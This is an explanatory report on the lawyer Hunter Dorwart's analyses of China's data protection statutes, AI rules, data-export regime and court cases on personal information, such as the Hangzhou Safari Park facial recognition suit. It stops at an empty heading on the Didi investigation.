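# Hunter Dorwart on China's data protection, algorithm and generative AI rules

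## Who is Hunter Dorwart, and which Chinese rules does Dorwart write about?

Hunter Dorwart is a privacy lawyer who writes in English about Chinese data protection and technology law. Dorwart's main pieces on China date from 2021 to 2023, when China adopted its first comprehensive data protection law, the Personal Information Protection Law (PIPL), and introduced separate rules on recommendation algorithms, synthetic media and generative AI. Dorwart spent part of that time at the Future of Privacy Forum, a think tank in Washington, and later moved to the law firm Bird & Bird.

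### Career

Dorwart worked on telecommunications policy before moving to data protection. The earliest positions listed on the Future of Privacy Forum's staff page, *Hunter Dorwart*, are at a boutique law firm and the International Bar Association, a worldwide lawyers' organisation, where Dorwart helped coordinate a project on the legal implications of artificial intelligence. Dorwart then worked with the Telecommunications Industry Association, a trade body that sets technical standards, and with the Federal Communications Commission, the US communications regulator, on global digital development.

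At the Forum, Dorwart joined the Global Privacy team, analysing bills, laws and regulatory decisions from around the world. Dorwart has also contributed to DigiChina, a Stanford University project that translates and analyses Chinese technology policy. Its profile, *Hunter Dorwart*, gives Dorwart's title at the Forum as Policy Fellow. By February 2022 the title was Policy Counsel. Besides work on China, the Forum lists posts by Dorwart on Indonesia's data protection bill and on open banking.

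Dorwart's latest post on record is as an associate in Bird & Bird's Privacy & Data Protection Group in London. This comes from *Hunter Dorwart*, an undated entry that the firm supplied to Legal 500, a directory of lawyers. The entry lists more than four years in data protection and technology governance, and time living and working in the United States, Europe and China. It describes practical work, including explaining new technology laws to clients, drafting privacy policies, auditing compliance and arranging transfers of data across borders. Much of Dorwart's writing on China is also practical and addresses organisations that need to know whether a Chinese law applies to them and what to do if it does.

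### Writings on China

Four pieces carry most of Dorwart's analysis of Chinese data law:

- Summer 2021, an analysis with Gabriela Zanfir-Fortuna, a colleague: the Future of Privacy Forum's *Spotlight on the Emerging Chinese Data Protection Framework* (2021), on the official investigation of the ride-hailing company Didi Chuxing.
- August 2021, an explainer by Forum staff: the Future of Privacy Forum's *China's New Comprehensive Data Protection Law* (2021), on the PIPL.
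- February 2022, a compliance guide, sole author: Dorwart's *Demystifying Data Localization in China* (2022), on when organisations must keep data inside the country and how they may send it out.
- 2022 in draft and 2023 in print, an academic paper, sole author: Dorwart's *Chinese Data Protection in Transition* (2022), on the role of courts. Dorwart wrote it for a data protection conference in Brussels, and Matsumi, Hallinan and colleagues (2023), in *Data Protection and Privacy, Volume 15*, printed it as their third chapter.

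The two pieces Dorwart wrote alone are the safest guide to Dorwart's own opinions. A team wrote the PIPL explainer, but the paper on courts repeats several of its sentences almost word for word, so Dorwart agreed with it on at least those points.

Other related texts need more careful attribution. A Forum colleague wrote *China's Car Privacy and Security Regulation is Effective on October 1, 2021* (2021) and thanked Dorwart for a contribution. Bird & Bird's *What You Need to Know About China's New Generative AI Measures* and *AI Governance in China* are client notes, which this report treats as the firm's view. DigiChina's *How Will China's Generative AI Regulations Shape the Future?* (2023) collects expert reactions, and each opinion belongs to the expert who signed it.

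### How Chinese rules rank

The National People's Congress (China's legislature) or its Standing Committee adopts statutes, which rank just below the constitution. The State Council, China's cabinet, issues administrative regulations to put statutes into effect. Ministries and bodies of similar standing issue departmental rules, usually titled "measures" or "provisions". All of these bind companies, and a lower text may not contradict a higher one. Technical standards rank below them, and the most important ones for data protection are voluntary.

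English-language writers tend to blur these ranks. The Forum's post on cars calls a set of departmental "provisions" a regulation, and so does Dorwart's guide. Rank matters because it determines who can change what. Article 13 of the PIPL requires an organisation to have a legal ground, such as consent or a contract, before it handles anyone's personal information. The list of grounds ends with other circumstances provided by "laws and administrative regulations", so the State Council could add a ground, but a ministry acting alone could not.

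The end of Article 38, on sending personal information abroad, also lets the national internet regulator set further conditions for a transfer without waiting for the State Council, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's explainer. Dorwart's guide mentions only laws and administrative regulations here, a small omission that leaves out the authority best placed to open a new transfer route quickly.

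Voluntary standards have more influence than their legal status suggests. Before the PIPL, China's fullest set of data protection rules was a standard, the Personal Information Security Specification. IPKat's *China Passes Its First Comprehensive Data Protection Law* (2021) describes such standards as nonbinding but by far the most concrete rules at the time. DigiChina's *China's Draft Privacy Law Both Builds On and Complicates Its Data Governance* (2020) also calls the Specification technically nonbinding, but says it greatly influenced companies doing business in China. Standards can also later become binding rules. According to Dorwart's guide, regulators will probably publish tests for identifying critical infrastructure as national standards first, then write them into ministry rules.

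China's rules on exporting data are spread across a statute, a regulation, draft measures and a draft standard. The statute, the Cybersecurity Law, requires operators of "critical information infrastructure" to store personal information and "important data" in China, and to pass a security assessment before sending any of it abroad. A State Council regulation defines those operators by industry, such as energy, transport and finance, and by how much harm a breakdown or leak would do. Draft measures from the internet regulator, which Dorwart's guide goes through, extended the assessment to any other organisation that handled the personal information of at least a million people, or that had sent abroad the data of more than 100,000 people or sensitive data on more than 10,000. The statute alone does not make clear whether a login for a company's London office counts as an export, but the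 draft standard treats data as sent abroad if someone outside the country can view it, even if it never leaves a server in China.

The authorities can take years to finalize the lower layers of rules. Davis Wright Tremaine (2017), an American law firm, reported that the regulator published draft measures on data exports on 11 April 2017, some weeks before the Cybersecurity Law took effect. Nearly five years later, Dorwart's guide still relied on a draft, though a newer one. Several of its steps therefore rest on texts that the authorities could still change, as the guide warns.

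In Dorwart's account, companies need to look beyond the formal rank of rules. Dorwart's paper on courts argues that complying with the law in China largely means working out what the central authorities want, and that these authorities often draw up guidelines before any statute passes. For example, the guide says regulators seem to have told individual businesses directly that they count as critical infrastructure, though Dorwart calls the evidence for this anecdotal. If it is right, a company could conclude from the published texts that a rule did not apply and then learn otherwise from an official.

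### The Cyberspace Administration of China

The internet regulator in these examples is the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC). Dorwart's paper on courts describes it as a supra-ministerial body formed in a reorganisation of the central bureaucracy. It also serves as the office of a Communist Party commission on cyberspace. The CAC drafts rules, runs the security assessments for data exports and leads enforcement of the PIPL. It lacks the independence from government that European law requires of data protection authorities, and the PIPL did not create a separate body with that independence.

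Outsiders got an early look at the CAC's powers in the Didi case. On 2 July 2021, two days after Didi raised $4 billion in its New York listing, the CAC announced a cybersecurity review of the company and ordered it to stop registering new users during the review. Regulators then asked app stores to remove 25 related apps and opened reviews of three more companies. Dorwart and Zanfir-Fortuna, writing for the Future of Privacy Forum, ranked these among the toughest preliminary measures any digital regulator had taken in a data investigation. The CAC had published no detailed reasons, so their account of its motives is informed inference.

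They also found it hard to say where in the bureaucracy the case had started. Twelve ministries help coordinate cybersecurity reviews, and by mid-July more than six agencies were investigating Didi's share listing. The Ministry of Public Security oversees critical infrastructure, and the People's Bank of China, the central bank, has rules on sending financial information abroad. The CAC leads, but a company may have to answer to several authorities at once.

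### The three data laws and their European model

China took a long time to pass a general data protection statute. Dorwart dates the start of legislative work to 2001. DigiChina's 2020 article begins its account in 2003, when the State Council gave the task to the Institute of Law at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences. Both describe a 2005 draft law that did not advance. For more than a decade afterward, the government relied on separate rules for fields such as banking, telecommunications and healthcare.

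The Cybersecurity Law, in force since June 2017, covers network security. It applies to "network operators", a term that, as DigiChina points out, includes almost every business in China that uses a network. It also has a chapter on personal information, and it was the usual reference for privacy in China until the newer laws arrived.

The Data Security Law of 2021 covers all kinds of data, including data that isn't about individuals, such as industrial statistics or maps. It focuses mainly on national security. The law gives special protection to "important data", a category that Dorwart's guide describes as broad and ambiguous, and requires organisations to get official permission before giving data stored in China to foreign courts or police. An article in China Leadership Monitor, a journal on Chinese politics, argues that the law's wider effects depend on how particular regions and industries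 carry it out, and uses car manufacturing and its data as the test case.

The PIPL, also from 2021, governs when organisations may use information about identifiable people and what rights those people have. It binds public bodies as well as companies. It also contains security provisions throughout, particularly on transfers abroad.

These three statutes have equal rank, so none of them automatically overrides the others where they overlap. For example, DigiChina's article notes that the Cybersecurity Law allowed personal information to be collected and used only with consent, while the draft PIPL allowed several other grounds. The Civil Code, China's general code of private law, complicates matters further because it has its own chapter on privacy and personal information and gives people a basis for suing. Practitioners now tend to treat all these laws as one system. Chambers' *Data Protection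 & Privacy 2026* (2026), a guide for lawyers, calls the three statutes the "Three Fundamental Laws" and places four key regulations beneath them. It finds the Civil Code's data privacy provisions basically consistent with the statutes.

Dorwart usually compares Chinese rules with the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018. The GDPR treats data protection as a fundamental right. It sets conditions for using personal data, gives individuals rights over it and has independent authorities to enforce both. *Data Regulation with Chinese Characteristics* contrasts this rights-based approach with the commercial emphasis of American telecommunications law and the security emphasis of China's Cybersecurity Law. The comparison with Europe is natural because Chinese drafters studied the GDPR closely, but the terms differ. The GDPR's "controller", whoever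 decides why and how to use personal data, corresponds to the PIPL's "personal information handler". Dorwart's guide uses "data controller" for both, which helps European readers but hides that Chinese legislation has its own term.

### The AI rules and the table of dates

China's AI rules rank below its data laws in the legal hierarchy. In September 2021 several ministries promised a framework for regulating algorithms within three years, and the CAC and other ministries then issued departmental rules for one technology after another. According to Bird & Bird's note on AI governance, this narrow targeting is meant to avoid stifling innovation, and most Chinese documents on AI are non-mandatory, apart from the data laws and the CAC's own provisions. Zou and Zhang, in *Navigating China's Regulatory Approach to Generative Artificial Intelligence and Large Language Models*, cite an assessment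 that by 2023 China was the first country with detailed, binding rules on some of the most common uses of AI.

The authorities can also issue departmental rules quickly when they want to. The CAC published its draft rules on generative AI on 11 April 2023, and the final version was in force by mid-August, whereas the rules on data exports went through years of drafts. A timeline by the lawyer Jingyuan Shi in *China and Asia Pacific*, Shi (2026), includes later measures on labelling AI-generated content, on ethical review and on AI services that imitate human companions.

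The table lists the main texts Dorwart writes about. The last entry is an academic proposal for a general law on AI, from a team at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences.

| Text | Rank | Adopted or issued | In force |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity Law | Statute | November 2016 | 1 June 2017 |
| Civil Code | Statute | 28 May 2020 | 1 January 2021 |
| Data Security Law | Statute | 10 June 2021 | 1 September 2021 |
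| Personal Information Protection Law | Statute | 20 August 2021 | 1 November 2021 |
| Recommendation provisions | Departmental rules | 31 December 2021 | 1 March 2022 |
| Deep synthesis provisions | Departmental rules | November 2022 | January 2023 |
| Generative AI Measures | Departmental rules | July 2023 | 15 August 2023 |
| Scholars' draft AI law | Proposal, no official force | 2023 | Never |

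## How does Dorwart read the Personal Information Protection Law?

Dorwart reads the PIPL as a law that borrows much of its structure from the GDPR but also serves national security and "digital sovereignty", meaning the state's power to control what happens to Chinese data, even abroad. Dorwart set out this reading with two colleagues, Gabriela Zanfir-Fortuna and Clarisse Girot, in the Future of Privacy Forum's August 2021 explainer, which they wrote within days of the law's adoption.

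The authors do not find the borrowing surprising, since China, as a civil law country, often takes ideas from continental European codes. They think the PIPL differs from most data protection laws in its range of aims. It restricts data exports, lets the government act against foreign companies and countries, and commits China to helping write international data protection rules.

### What the law shares with the GDPR

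The PIPL defines personal information about as broadly as the GDPR does, as any recorded information related to an identified or identifiable person. Only anonymised information falls outside the law, and anonymisation must be irreversible. A hospital that replaces patients' names with codes but keeps the key still holds personal information. "Handling" covers everything from collection to deletion, so an organisation needs a legal ground before it collects any personal information.

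Like the GDPR, the law also places most duties on the handler. A contractor that works on the handler's behalf, called an "entrusted person" in the PIPL and a "processor" in the GDPR, must keep to an agreement with the handler. Lee (2021), in *Personal Data, Global Effects*, a DigiChina article on the law's first draft, explains that the Chinese word for handler, *chulizhe*, elsewhere means a processor in the GDPR's sense. The legislature's English version, which appears in China Justice Observer's *Personal Information Protection Law of China(2021)* (2021), calls the handler a "personal information processor", so a European lawyer using it could assign most of the law's duties to the wrong company.

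Individuals can see and copy their information, correct it, have it deleted in certain cases, withdraw consent and ask a handler to explain its rules. They can also have their information sent to another handler, a right known as data portability, which the legislature added in the third version of the bill. Close relatives can use several of these rights after a person's death, whereas the GDPR does not cover the dead.

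Like the GDPR, the PIPL applies to some foreign organisations with no local presence. Under Article 3, a shop in Berlin that sells to people in Shanghai has to comply, and so does a foreign firm that analyses the behaviour of people in China. Both must appoint a representative in China. Article 3 also extends the law to "other circumstances" set out in laws or administrative regulations. As the explainer notes, the GDPR has no direct equivalent to this clause, which allows the State Council to extend the law's reach without the legislature's approval.

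### Legal grounds, sensitive information and the regulator

Article 13 of the PIPL has no "legitimate interests" ground for using personal data, and this is the difference from the GDPR that matters most for everyday business. The GDPR lets a company use personal data for its own legitimate interests, such as preventing fraud, unless the individual's interests outweigh them. Under the PIPL, the company must rely on another legal ground, such as a contract or a legal duty, or ask for consent.

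Dorwart and the co-authors still considered Article 13 an improvement. Companies had found the earlier reliance on consent too rigid, and scholars thought it gave people only artificial protection. The PIPL puts its grounds on an equal footing and includes one for managing employees. Dorwart and the co-authors saw this as a possible sign that regulations would later add something like legitimate interests. The main regulation issued since, the State Council's Regulation on Network Data Security Management of September 2024, adds no new ground in its chapter on personal information (English text in Sabio 2025, *Regulation on Network Data Security Management*).

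The two laws also treat sensitive information differently. The GDPR has a closed list of special categories, such as health and religion. Under Article 28 of the PIPL, information is sensitive if a leak or misuse could easily damage someone's dignity, safety or property. Its examples include financial accounts and location tracking, which are not on the GDPR's list. To process sensitive information, a handler must have a specific purpose, a real need and strict safeguards. It must also get "separate consent", meaning agreement to that particular use rather than to a general privacy policy.

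The PIPL's list of sensitive personal information is open-ended, and it has grown. According to the explainer, the PIPL had no specific provision on criminal convictions. A voluntary national standard from 2025 now counts them as sensitive, according to Chambers. The same standard treats a combination of ordinary details as sensitive if together they could cause harm. Lawyers at the Chinese firm Global Law Office, writing in the Chambers guide, complain that this test is subjective and hard to apply. The European list gives companies more certainty about which data is sensitive.

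The authors also stress the lack of an independent regulator. The CAC helped write the law it enforces. NPC Observer's *Personal Information Protection Law of the People's Republic of China* lists it, under its Party name, as one of the two principal drafters.

### Automated decisions and large platforms

Article 24 covers automated decision-making, which the law defines as using software to analyse or assess a person's habits, interests, finances, health or credit and then make a decision. It imposes these duties:

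- The handler must make the decision-making transparent and the results fair. It may not set unreasonably different prices or other terms for different people.
- A handler that uses automated decisions to push content or marketing must offer an option that ignores personal characteristics, or an easy way to refuse.
- If an automated decision has a major influence on someone's rights and interests, that person can demand an explanation and refuse to accept a decision made by software alone.

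If a travel app shows a regular customer a higher price than a new customer for the same hotel room, the rule on prices applies, and the app would have to show that the difference is "reasonable", which the law does not define. If a lender's software rejects a loan application, the applicant can ask why and insist that a person take part in the decision. Article 55 requires the handler to assess the likely effects on individuals before it starts using software to make such decisions. The GDPR also restricts significant decisions made by software alone, but it has no express rule on unfair prices.

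In the explainer, the last of these rights belongs to anyone who "believes" a decision has a major influence. The adopted text refers to decisions that do have one, which makes it easier for a company to dispute a request.

Article 58 adds duties for important internet platforms with very many users and complex businesses. These platforms must set up a body, composed mainly of outsiders, to supervise their data protection, write fair rules for the businesses that use the platform, and publish regular reports. They must also stop serving any business on the platform that seriously breaks the law in handling personal information. The explainer misstates this last duty as requiring platforms to cease their own services when they commit a serious violation. The rule makes a company such as an app store responsible for policing others. The authors compared these provisions with the EU's Digital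 Services Act, then still a draft, and noted that the PIPL set no user threshold for a large platform.

### Sending data abroad

Dorwart and the co-authors find the law's mixture of aims clearest in its chapter on data exports. Article 38 requires a handler to have a genuine need to send personal information abroad and to meet one of these conditions:

- pass a security assessment organised by the CAC;
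- obtain certification from a specialised body;
- sign a contract with the foreign recipient that follows the CAC's standard contract;
- meet another condition set by law, administrative regulation or the CAC.

The handler must also tell individuals which party will receive their information and obtain their separate consent. Article 40 extends the Cybersecurity Law's storage and assessment duties from operators of critical infrastructure to any handler whose data exceeds a limit set by the CAC.

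Certification and standard contracts both exist under the GDPR, but China left out "adequacy", the EU's system for declaring that another country protects data well enough for it to flow there freely. The authors think the omission was deliberate and trace it to influential Chinese academics who saw both the European system and a rival one among Pacific economies as blocs that shut other countries out. China instead left room for mutual recognition agreements, which the authors connect with its Belt and Road programme of overseas investment and trade.

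Article 42 lets the CAC blacklist a foreign organisation that violates Chinese citizens' data rights or harms national security or the public interest, and then limit or ban transfers to it. Article 43 lets China respond in kind to a country that adopts discriminatory data protection measures against it. The explainer calls these responses "retaliatory". Creemers and Webster (2021) first used the same word in *Translation*, DigiChina's English version of the adopted law, but corrected it to "reciprocal" two days after publication. The legislature's own version uses "countermeasures". "Reciprocal" suggests a proportionate response, though Article 43 sets no limit beyond "actual circumstances".

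Lee had already called national security the most significant difference between the first draft and the GDPR. The adopted law supports both that view and the explainer's, because a company can follow every privacy rule and still lose access to Chinese data over a dispute between governments.

### The maximum fine

For an ordinary violation, Article 66 requires the authorities to order a correction and confiscate unlawful income. If the company refuses to make the correction, they also fine it up to RMB 1 million. For a grave violation, authorities at provincial level or above can fine the company up to RMB 50 million or 5% of the previous year's revenue.

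For a company with annual revenue of RMB 2 billion, the limit of 5 per cent of revenue is RMB 100 million (about $15 million at the explainer's exchange rate), twice the fixed limit of RMB 50 million. The two limits are equal at revenue of RMB 1 billion, and below that the fixed limit is higher. The GDPR specifies that the higher limit applies, but Article 66 does not specify either one. The company could therefore be fined as much as RMB 100 million only if Chinese authorities can also choose the higher limit.

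The explainer also notes that the law does not specify whether revenue means global revenue. If the same company earned only RMB 400 million in China and only Chinese revenue counted, 5% would be RMB 20 million, so the maximum would be the fixed limit of RMB 50 million. Counting global revenue would raise the maximum to RMB 100 million. Chambers describes the basis in 2026 as turnover "at the company level", which doesn't settle whether foreign sales count. The GDPR expressly uses worldwide turnover.

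Managers also face personal penalties. In serious cases, the people directly responsible can be fined between RMB 100,000 and RMB 1 million and barred from senior posts for a period.

### Traces of earlier drafts

Some of the explainer's article numbers do not match the adopted law. It cites Articles 26 and 27 for cameras in public places, but Article 27 covers information that is already public. It also cites Article 21 instead of 20 for joint handlers, Article 22 instead of 21 for contractors, and Article 52 instead of 53 for the representatives of foreign companies. Lee's article on the first draft also uses Article 22 for contractors, so the authors probably carried over some numbers from their work on earlier versions.

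The explainer differs in substance from the adopted law on a few points. It lists the "orderly flow" of data among the law's official aims, but Article 1 as adopted leaves this out. Its quotation of Article 28 includes race and ethnicity as examples of sensitive information and refers to discrimination. The adopted article mentions neither race nor ethnicity, and refers instead to harm to dignity. The explainer also leaves open whether treaties could govern data exports in general or only requests from foreign courts and police. Article 38 resolves this by allowing treaties to set the conditions for exports.

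The most important discrepancy is that the adopted law protects people against the state less than the explainer suggests. According to the explainer, state bodies must notify people and obtain their consent, with some exceptions. Article 35 mentions only notice, and waives even that if notifying people would impede the body's official duties. Article 13 also lets an organisation handle personal information without consent when it needs the information to carry out a statutory duty.

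### Mark Jia's explanation

This weakness is central to a different account of why China adopted privacy laws. In *Authoritarian Privacy* (2024), Mark Jia, a law professor at Georgetown University, accepts that China wanted to build its digital economy, gain influence abroad and protect national security. Jia argues that these motives together are only part of the explanation, and that the rest is public anger.

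As Chinese life quickly moved online, ordinary people became exposed to data thieves, intrusive companies and careless local officials. A series of scandals followed, and Communist Party bodies began to describe privacy violations as a source of social instability. In Jia's account, the leadership responded by presenting itself as the protector of people's privacy from everyone else. Privacy law could improve the government's reputation and soften criticism of its own surveillance. Jia concludes that China's leaders enacted privacy laws to maintain the surveillance state.

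Official publicity still follows this pattern. The People's Daily article *China strengthens privacy protection as infringement cases revealed* (2026) presents criminal networks and corrupt insiders as the culprits and the police as the protectors.

Jia's theory explains parts of the PIPL that national security does not, such as the ban on unfair automated pricing and the duties of large platforms. It also explains the generous exceptions for state bodies. The theory is hard to test from the statute alone, because almost any popular consumer law could make a government look better, so Jia also draws on speeches, state media, court cases and enforcement campaigns. The explainer relies mainly on the law's text and stated objectives. It mentions growing public concern about facial recognition, but does not use this to explain why the government acted. The two readings are compatible, and Jia's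 adds the domestic politics that the explainer mostly leaves out.

### How later rules filled the gaps

The PIPL left many details to later rules, and by 2026 the authorities had supplied most of them. The changes to data exports have been the most useful to companies. The CAC issued a standard contract, then in March 2024 relaxed the rules on when a company needs to use any of the formal routes. Chambers gives the limits as of March 2026, counting exports since 1 January of the same year:

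| What the organisation sends abroad | What it must do |
|---|---|
| Any "important data", or any personal information if it operates critical infrastructure | Pass a CAC security assessment |
| Personal information on more than 1 million people, or sensitive information on more than 10,000 | Pass a CAC security assessment |
| Personal information on 100,000 to 1 million people, or sensitive information on fewer than 10,000 | Sign the standard contract or obtain certification |
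| Personal information on fewer than 100,000 people, none of it sensitive | None of these routes |

The assessment limit for ordinary personal information is now ten times higher than in the draft that Dorwart's 2022 guide described. A company that signs the standard contract has to file it with the provincial CAC within 10 working days after it takes effect. Companies can skip the formal routes for exports needed to perform a contract with an individual, manage staff or respond to an emergency. The State Council's 2024 Regulation includes these exceptions and adds one for statutory duties, which gives them a firmer legal basis than CAC rules alone. The Jamestown Foundation's *Beijing’s Latest Data Security Regulations Create Framework*, however, points to features of the same Regulation that increase the risks for foreign companies. Article 54, for example, allows the authorities to take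 "necessary measures" against organisations abroad whose data handling harms Chinese security or citizens' rights.

The certification rules took longest to issue. The CAC and the market regulator released them in October 2025, and they took effect on 1 January 2026. Before applying for certification, a company must notify individuals, obtain their separate consent and assess the risks, according to China Daily's *China improves regulations on personal information outbound transfer* (2025). A certificate lasts three years. By January 2026 the CAC had announced only three approved certification bodies, and the Global Law Office lawyers thought the new route made little practical difference.

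Data portability was at first a right with no set conditions for using it. Creemers and Dorwart (2021), published in *Translation*, is an English version of the first attempt to set them, a draft that became the 2024 Regulation. The law firm Mayer Brown (2024) noted that the final text was the first to set binding conditions. A handler must provide a way to transfer information if it can verify who is asking, it collected the information by consent or under a contract, the transfer is technically feasible, and nobody else's rights suffer. The draft had no test of technical feasibility. The final rules brought China closer to Europe on portability, because the GDPR also has that test and limits portability to data that a company handles by consent or under a contract.

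The 2021 draft also said that organisations could not force people to identify themselves by face, fingerprint or other biometric data alone. The final Regulation omits that article, but measures that the CAC and the Ministry of Public Security brought into force in June 2025 contain a similar rule for faces. An organisation cannot make facial recognition the only option if another method would serve the same purpose. An employer that records attendance only by face scan is at risk, according to the Global Law Office lawyers. The measures generally require organisations to keep facial data on the recognition equipment itself, and to register with the authorities once they hold data on 100,000 people. HexCode (2026), in *Key Takeaways from the CAC’s Latest Enforcement Cases*, describes a September 2026 case against a property company as the first publicly reported enforcement of Article 26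 itself that the author had seen.

The 2024 Regulation also defined a large platform, which resolved the explainer's question about size. Such a platform has more than 50 million registered users or more than 10 million monthly active users, as well as a complex business and a significant effect on matters such as national security or the economy. In August 2026 the CAC proposed stricter rules for a wider group of organisations, those that handle data on at least 10 million people and meet similar tests of importance. According to Reed Smith's *China proposes enhanced data protection rules for large-scale personal information handlers* (2026), the outside supervision that Article 58 requires would become a committee of at least seven people, two-thirds of them outsiders, with an outsider as chair. The draft would also require these organisations to store personal information from their Chinese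 operations in mainland data centres, each run by an entity whose legal representative or ultimate controller is a Chinese national.

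## Does Dorwart think people in China can enforce their data rights?

Dorwart thinks they can, but mainly in small disputes. In the paper on courts, *Chinese Data Protection in Transition*, Dorwart describes people winning cases against a neighbour, a dry cleaner and an employer. But Dorwart expects courts to play a "backseat role" while regulators deal with the large internet companies.

Specialists had written a great deal about Chinese regulators but little about how courts were handling the new data rights. Dorwart's conference draft lists 16 judgments from China Judgments Online, a public database of court decisions. The draft may differ in detail from the chapter that Matsumi and colleagues published in May 2023. Nine of the judgments are in civil or administrative cases, and five are in criminal cases, mostly about buying, selling or stealing personal data. Dorwart lists the other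 two under public interest litigation, though both are also criminal rulings. Dorwart does not explain how the cases were chosen or claim that they are representative.

### Privacy and personal information in the Civil Code

Most of the civil plaintiffs relied on the Civil Code, which treats privacy and personal information separately. Article 1032 protects people's peace of life and the spaces, activities and information they want to keep from others. Article 1033 lists acts that require consent, such as sending nuisance messages, filming inside a hotel room and eavesdropping.

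Articles 1034 to 1039 protect personal information even if it isn't secret, such as a customer's phone number that all their friends know. They give people rights of access, correction and deletion like those in the PIPL, and generally require consent before anyone collects or uses their information. Handlers must also keep it secure.

The choice between the two can affect what a plaintiff has to prove. In *顾城、兰州城关物业服务集团有限公司等民事二审民事判决书* (2022), an appeal judgment from the Tianjin First Intermediate People's Court, a resident named Gu Cheng wanted a property company to delete his data. Gu argued that the lower court had wrongly treated his claim as one about privacy, and that he did not need evidence of a leak because he had never alleged one.

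Dorwart finds little in the privacy articles about how online platforms process data, and suggests this is one reason private lawsuits may not change the platforms much.

### Who wins in court

According to Dorwart, plaintiffs did better under the privacy articles than under those on personal information, and better against individuals than against companies or public bodies. These are the nine civil and administrative cases in the draft:

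| Dispute | Defendant | Result for the plaintiff |
|---|---|---|
| Camera pointed at a neighbour's door, Guangdong | Neighbour | Won on privacy |
| Customer's contact details posted online, Sichuan | Dry cleaner | Won on personal information |
| Dismissal for giving too little medical detail, Beijing | Employer | Won on personal information |
| Face scans for annual pass holders, Hangzhou | Safari park | Won on breach of contract |
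| Home visit using the address on a job application, Shandong | Boss | Lost on privacy |
| Maintenance records of used cars, Guangdong | App company | Lost on both |
| Loan default reported to a credit agency, Chongqing | Lending platform | Lost on personal information |
| Publication of the name of a man who had requested information, Beijing | Town government | Lost on privacy |
| Refusal to release information about a divorced person, Zhejiang | Civil affairs bureau | Lost on personal information |

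The table supports Dorwart only on public bodies, which won both their cases. Plaintiffs won one of the four cases that raised privacy, two of the five that raised personal information, and three of the five against businesses. Dorwart calls the Sichuan case a dispute between two individuals, but the defendant named in the case title is a dry-cleaning shop. Dorwart also says no private individual unconnected with a business won, but the boss in Shandong was an individual and won.

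Dorwart may have read more judgments than the draft lists, and he warns that the outcomes depended too much on the facts of each case to justify a general rule. Counting wins can also mislead, because the plaintiff in the Zhejiang case wanted someone else's information and his defeat protected that person's data.

### The Hangzhou zoo case

The best-known case on the list concerns Hangzhou Safari Park. In April 2019 Guo Bing, an associate professor of law, bought an annual pass there for himself and his wife for 1,360 yuan, and the park took their photographs and fingerprints. In October the park replaced its fingerprint machines with facial recognition and told pass holders they could not enter normally unless they registered their faces.

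Guo told Sixth Tone, in *A Professor, a Zoo, and the Future of Facial Recognition in China*, that he had found staff using their own phones to scan visitors' faces. He first hoped for a public interest lawsuit, but a friend in a prosecutor's office said prosecutors would need a very solid legal basis, so Guo sued the park himself on 28 October 2019. Within about a week, the park was letting visitors choose between fingerprints and face scans, according to the Hangzhou government's *Park alters entry rules following facial recognition tech lawsuit* (2019).

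The district court ruled in November 2020 that the park had broken its contract by changing the entry method on its own. It ordered the park to delete Guo's facial data, including the photographs, and to pay him 678 yuan for his contractual loss and 360 yuan for travel. The court refused to declare the park's notices invalid, reasoning that Guo had never agreed to the new terms, so they were not part of his contract and did not bind him (China Justice Observer, *Guo Bing v Hangzhou Wildlife World*).

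Both sides appealed. On 9 April 2021 the Hangzhou Intermediate People's Court upheld the judgment and ordered the park to delete Guo's fingerprints, since the park no longer used the fingerprint machines. Dorwart's draft does not mention the deletion order. It also calls Guo an attorney and says he received a total refund, whereas GRC World Forums reported that the court did not order the park to refund the pass.

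Guo called a judgment that only ordered his own data deleted "basically a waste of paper". He had wanted the courts to decide whether a business could require face scans at all, and argued that the judges avoided that question by finding that he had not consented to them. Lao (2022), a law professor at Tsinghua University, analyses both judgments in *“人脸识别第一案”判决的法理分析* and argues that the courts interpreted the law selectively in favour of industry. Lao thinks the result gives people little reason to sue and does not deter companies.

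The ruling on fingerprints could still help other plaintiffs. Guo had agreed to be fingerprinted, but the appeal court decided that the park had no reason to keep the prints. China Justice Observer's *China's First Facial Recognition Case* (2021) concludes that judges will examine whether data use is justified and necessary even when the person has agreed to it. In 2021, the Supreme People's Court also issued an interpretation on how courts should decide facial recognition cases.

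### Public interest suits against Tencent and Kuaishou

Guo told Sixth Tone that private lawsuits were too difficult for most people and that China did not allow American-style class actions. In civil public interest litigation, prosecutors or other authorised bodies sue on behalf of many people. Prosecutors already used such suits to enforce environmental and consumer law, and in June 2020 the Supreme People's Procuratorate, China's highest prosecuting body, said it would extend them to digital rights.

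At first, prosecutors mostly pursued people who had exploited weaknesses at large companies. One defendant worked for the delivery company Zhongtong and sold customers' personal information. Others used Baidu's password recovery system to break into accounts and sell what they found.

Dorwart saw two cases from 2021 as a sign that prosecutors might now pursue the platforms themselves. In August, prosecutors in Beijing's Haidian district sued Tencent, alleging that its messaging app WeChat broke child protection laws. Dorwart doesn't report the outcome. The short-video company Kuaishou had already settled a suit in Hangzhou over allegations that it collected children's information without telling their parents.

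Redian News' *儿童个人信息的司法保护*, on the judicial protection of children's data, appears to describe the Kuaishou case, though it does not name the company. By default, any user who followed a child's account could send the child private messages and obtain information such as the child's location and facial features. The Hangzhou Internet Court mediated an agreement in March 2021, and the company carried it out. The suit could therefore help every child on the app, whereas Guo's victory only removed his own data. But because the case ended in mediation, the court did not rule on which practices were illegal.

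### Why Dorwart expects regulators to lead

Dorwart's main reason is that companies in China pay most attention to regulators, which write the detailed rules and can punish one company severely as a warning to the rest. Dorwart illustrates this with the Chinese saying "kill the chicken to scare the monkey."

Courts have less power and often struggle to enforce their own judgments, especially if a defendant has friends in local government. Dorwart also thinks the Civil Code does too little to distinguish companies from private individuals, which leaves regulators to deal with the particular problems of large platforms.

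Still, Dorwart sees courts as useful because local officials do not always apply national laws, and regulators in Beijing cannot watch every shop or employer. Courts can settle smaller disputes, clarify vague terms and hear prosecutors' cases against larger companies.

Dorwart acknowledges that the evidence has a large gap, because most disputes in China end in mediation or a private settlement. Dorwart therefore cautions against reading too much into the rising number of judgments. But courts could also matter more than the judgments suggest, if companies delete data or pay compensation to avoid being sued. The safari park changed its entry rules within days of Guo's lawsuit, a year before any judgment.

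Dorwart also overstates the argument at one point, writing that data protection cases have so far concerned only disputes between private parties or with the government, not between people and companies. The draft includes suits against an app company, a lending platform, an employer and a safari park. Dorwart's conclusion that people mostly sue smaller defendants, not major platforms, describes the cases better.

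### The Didi investigation

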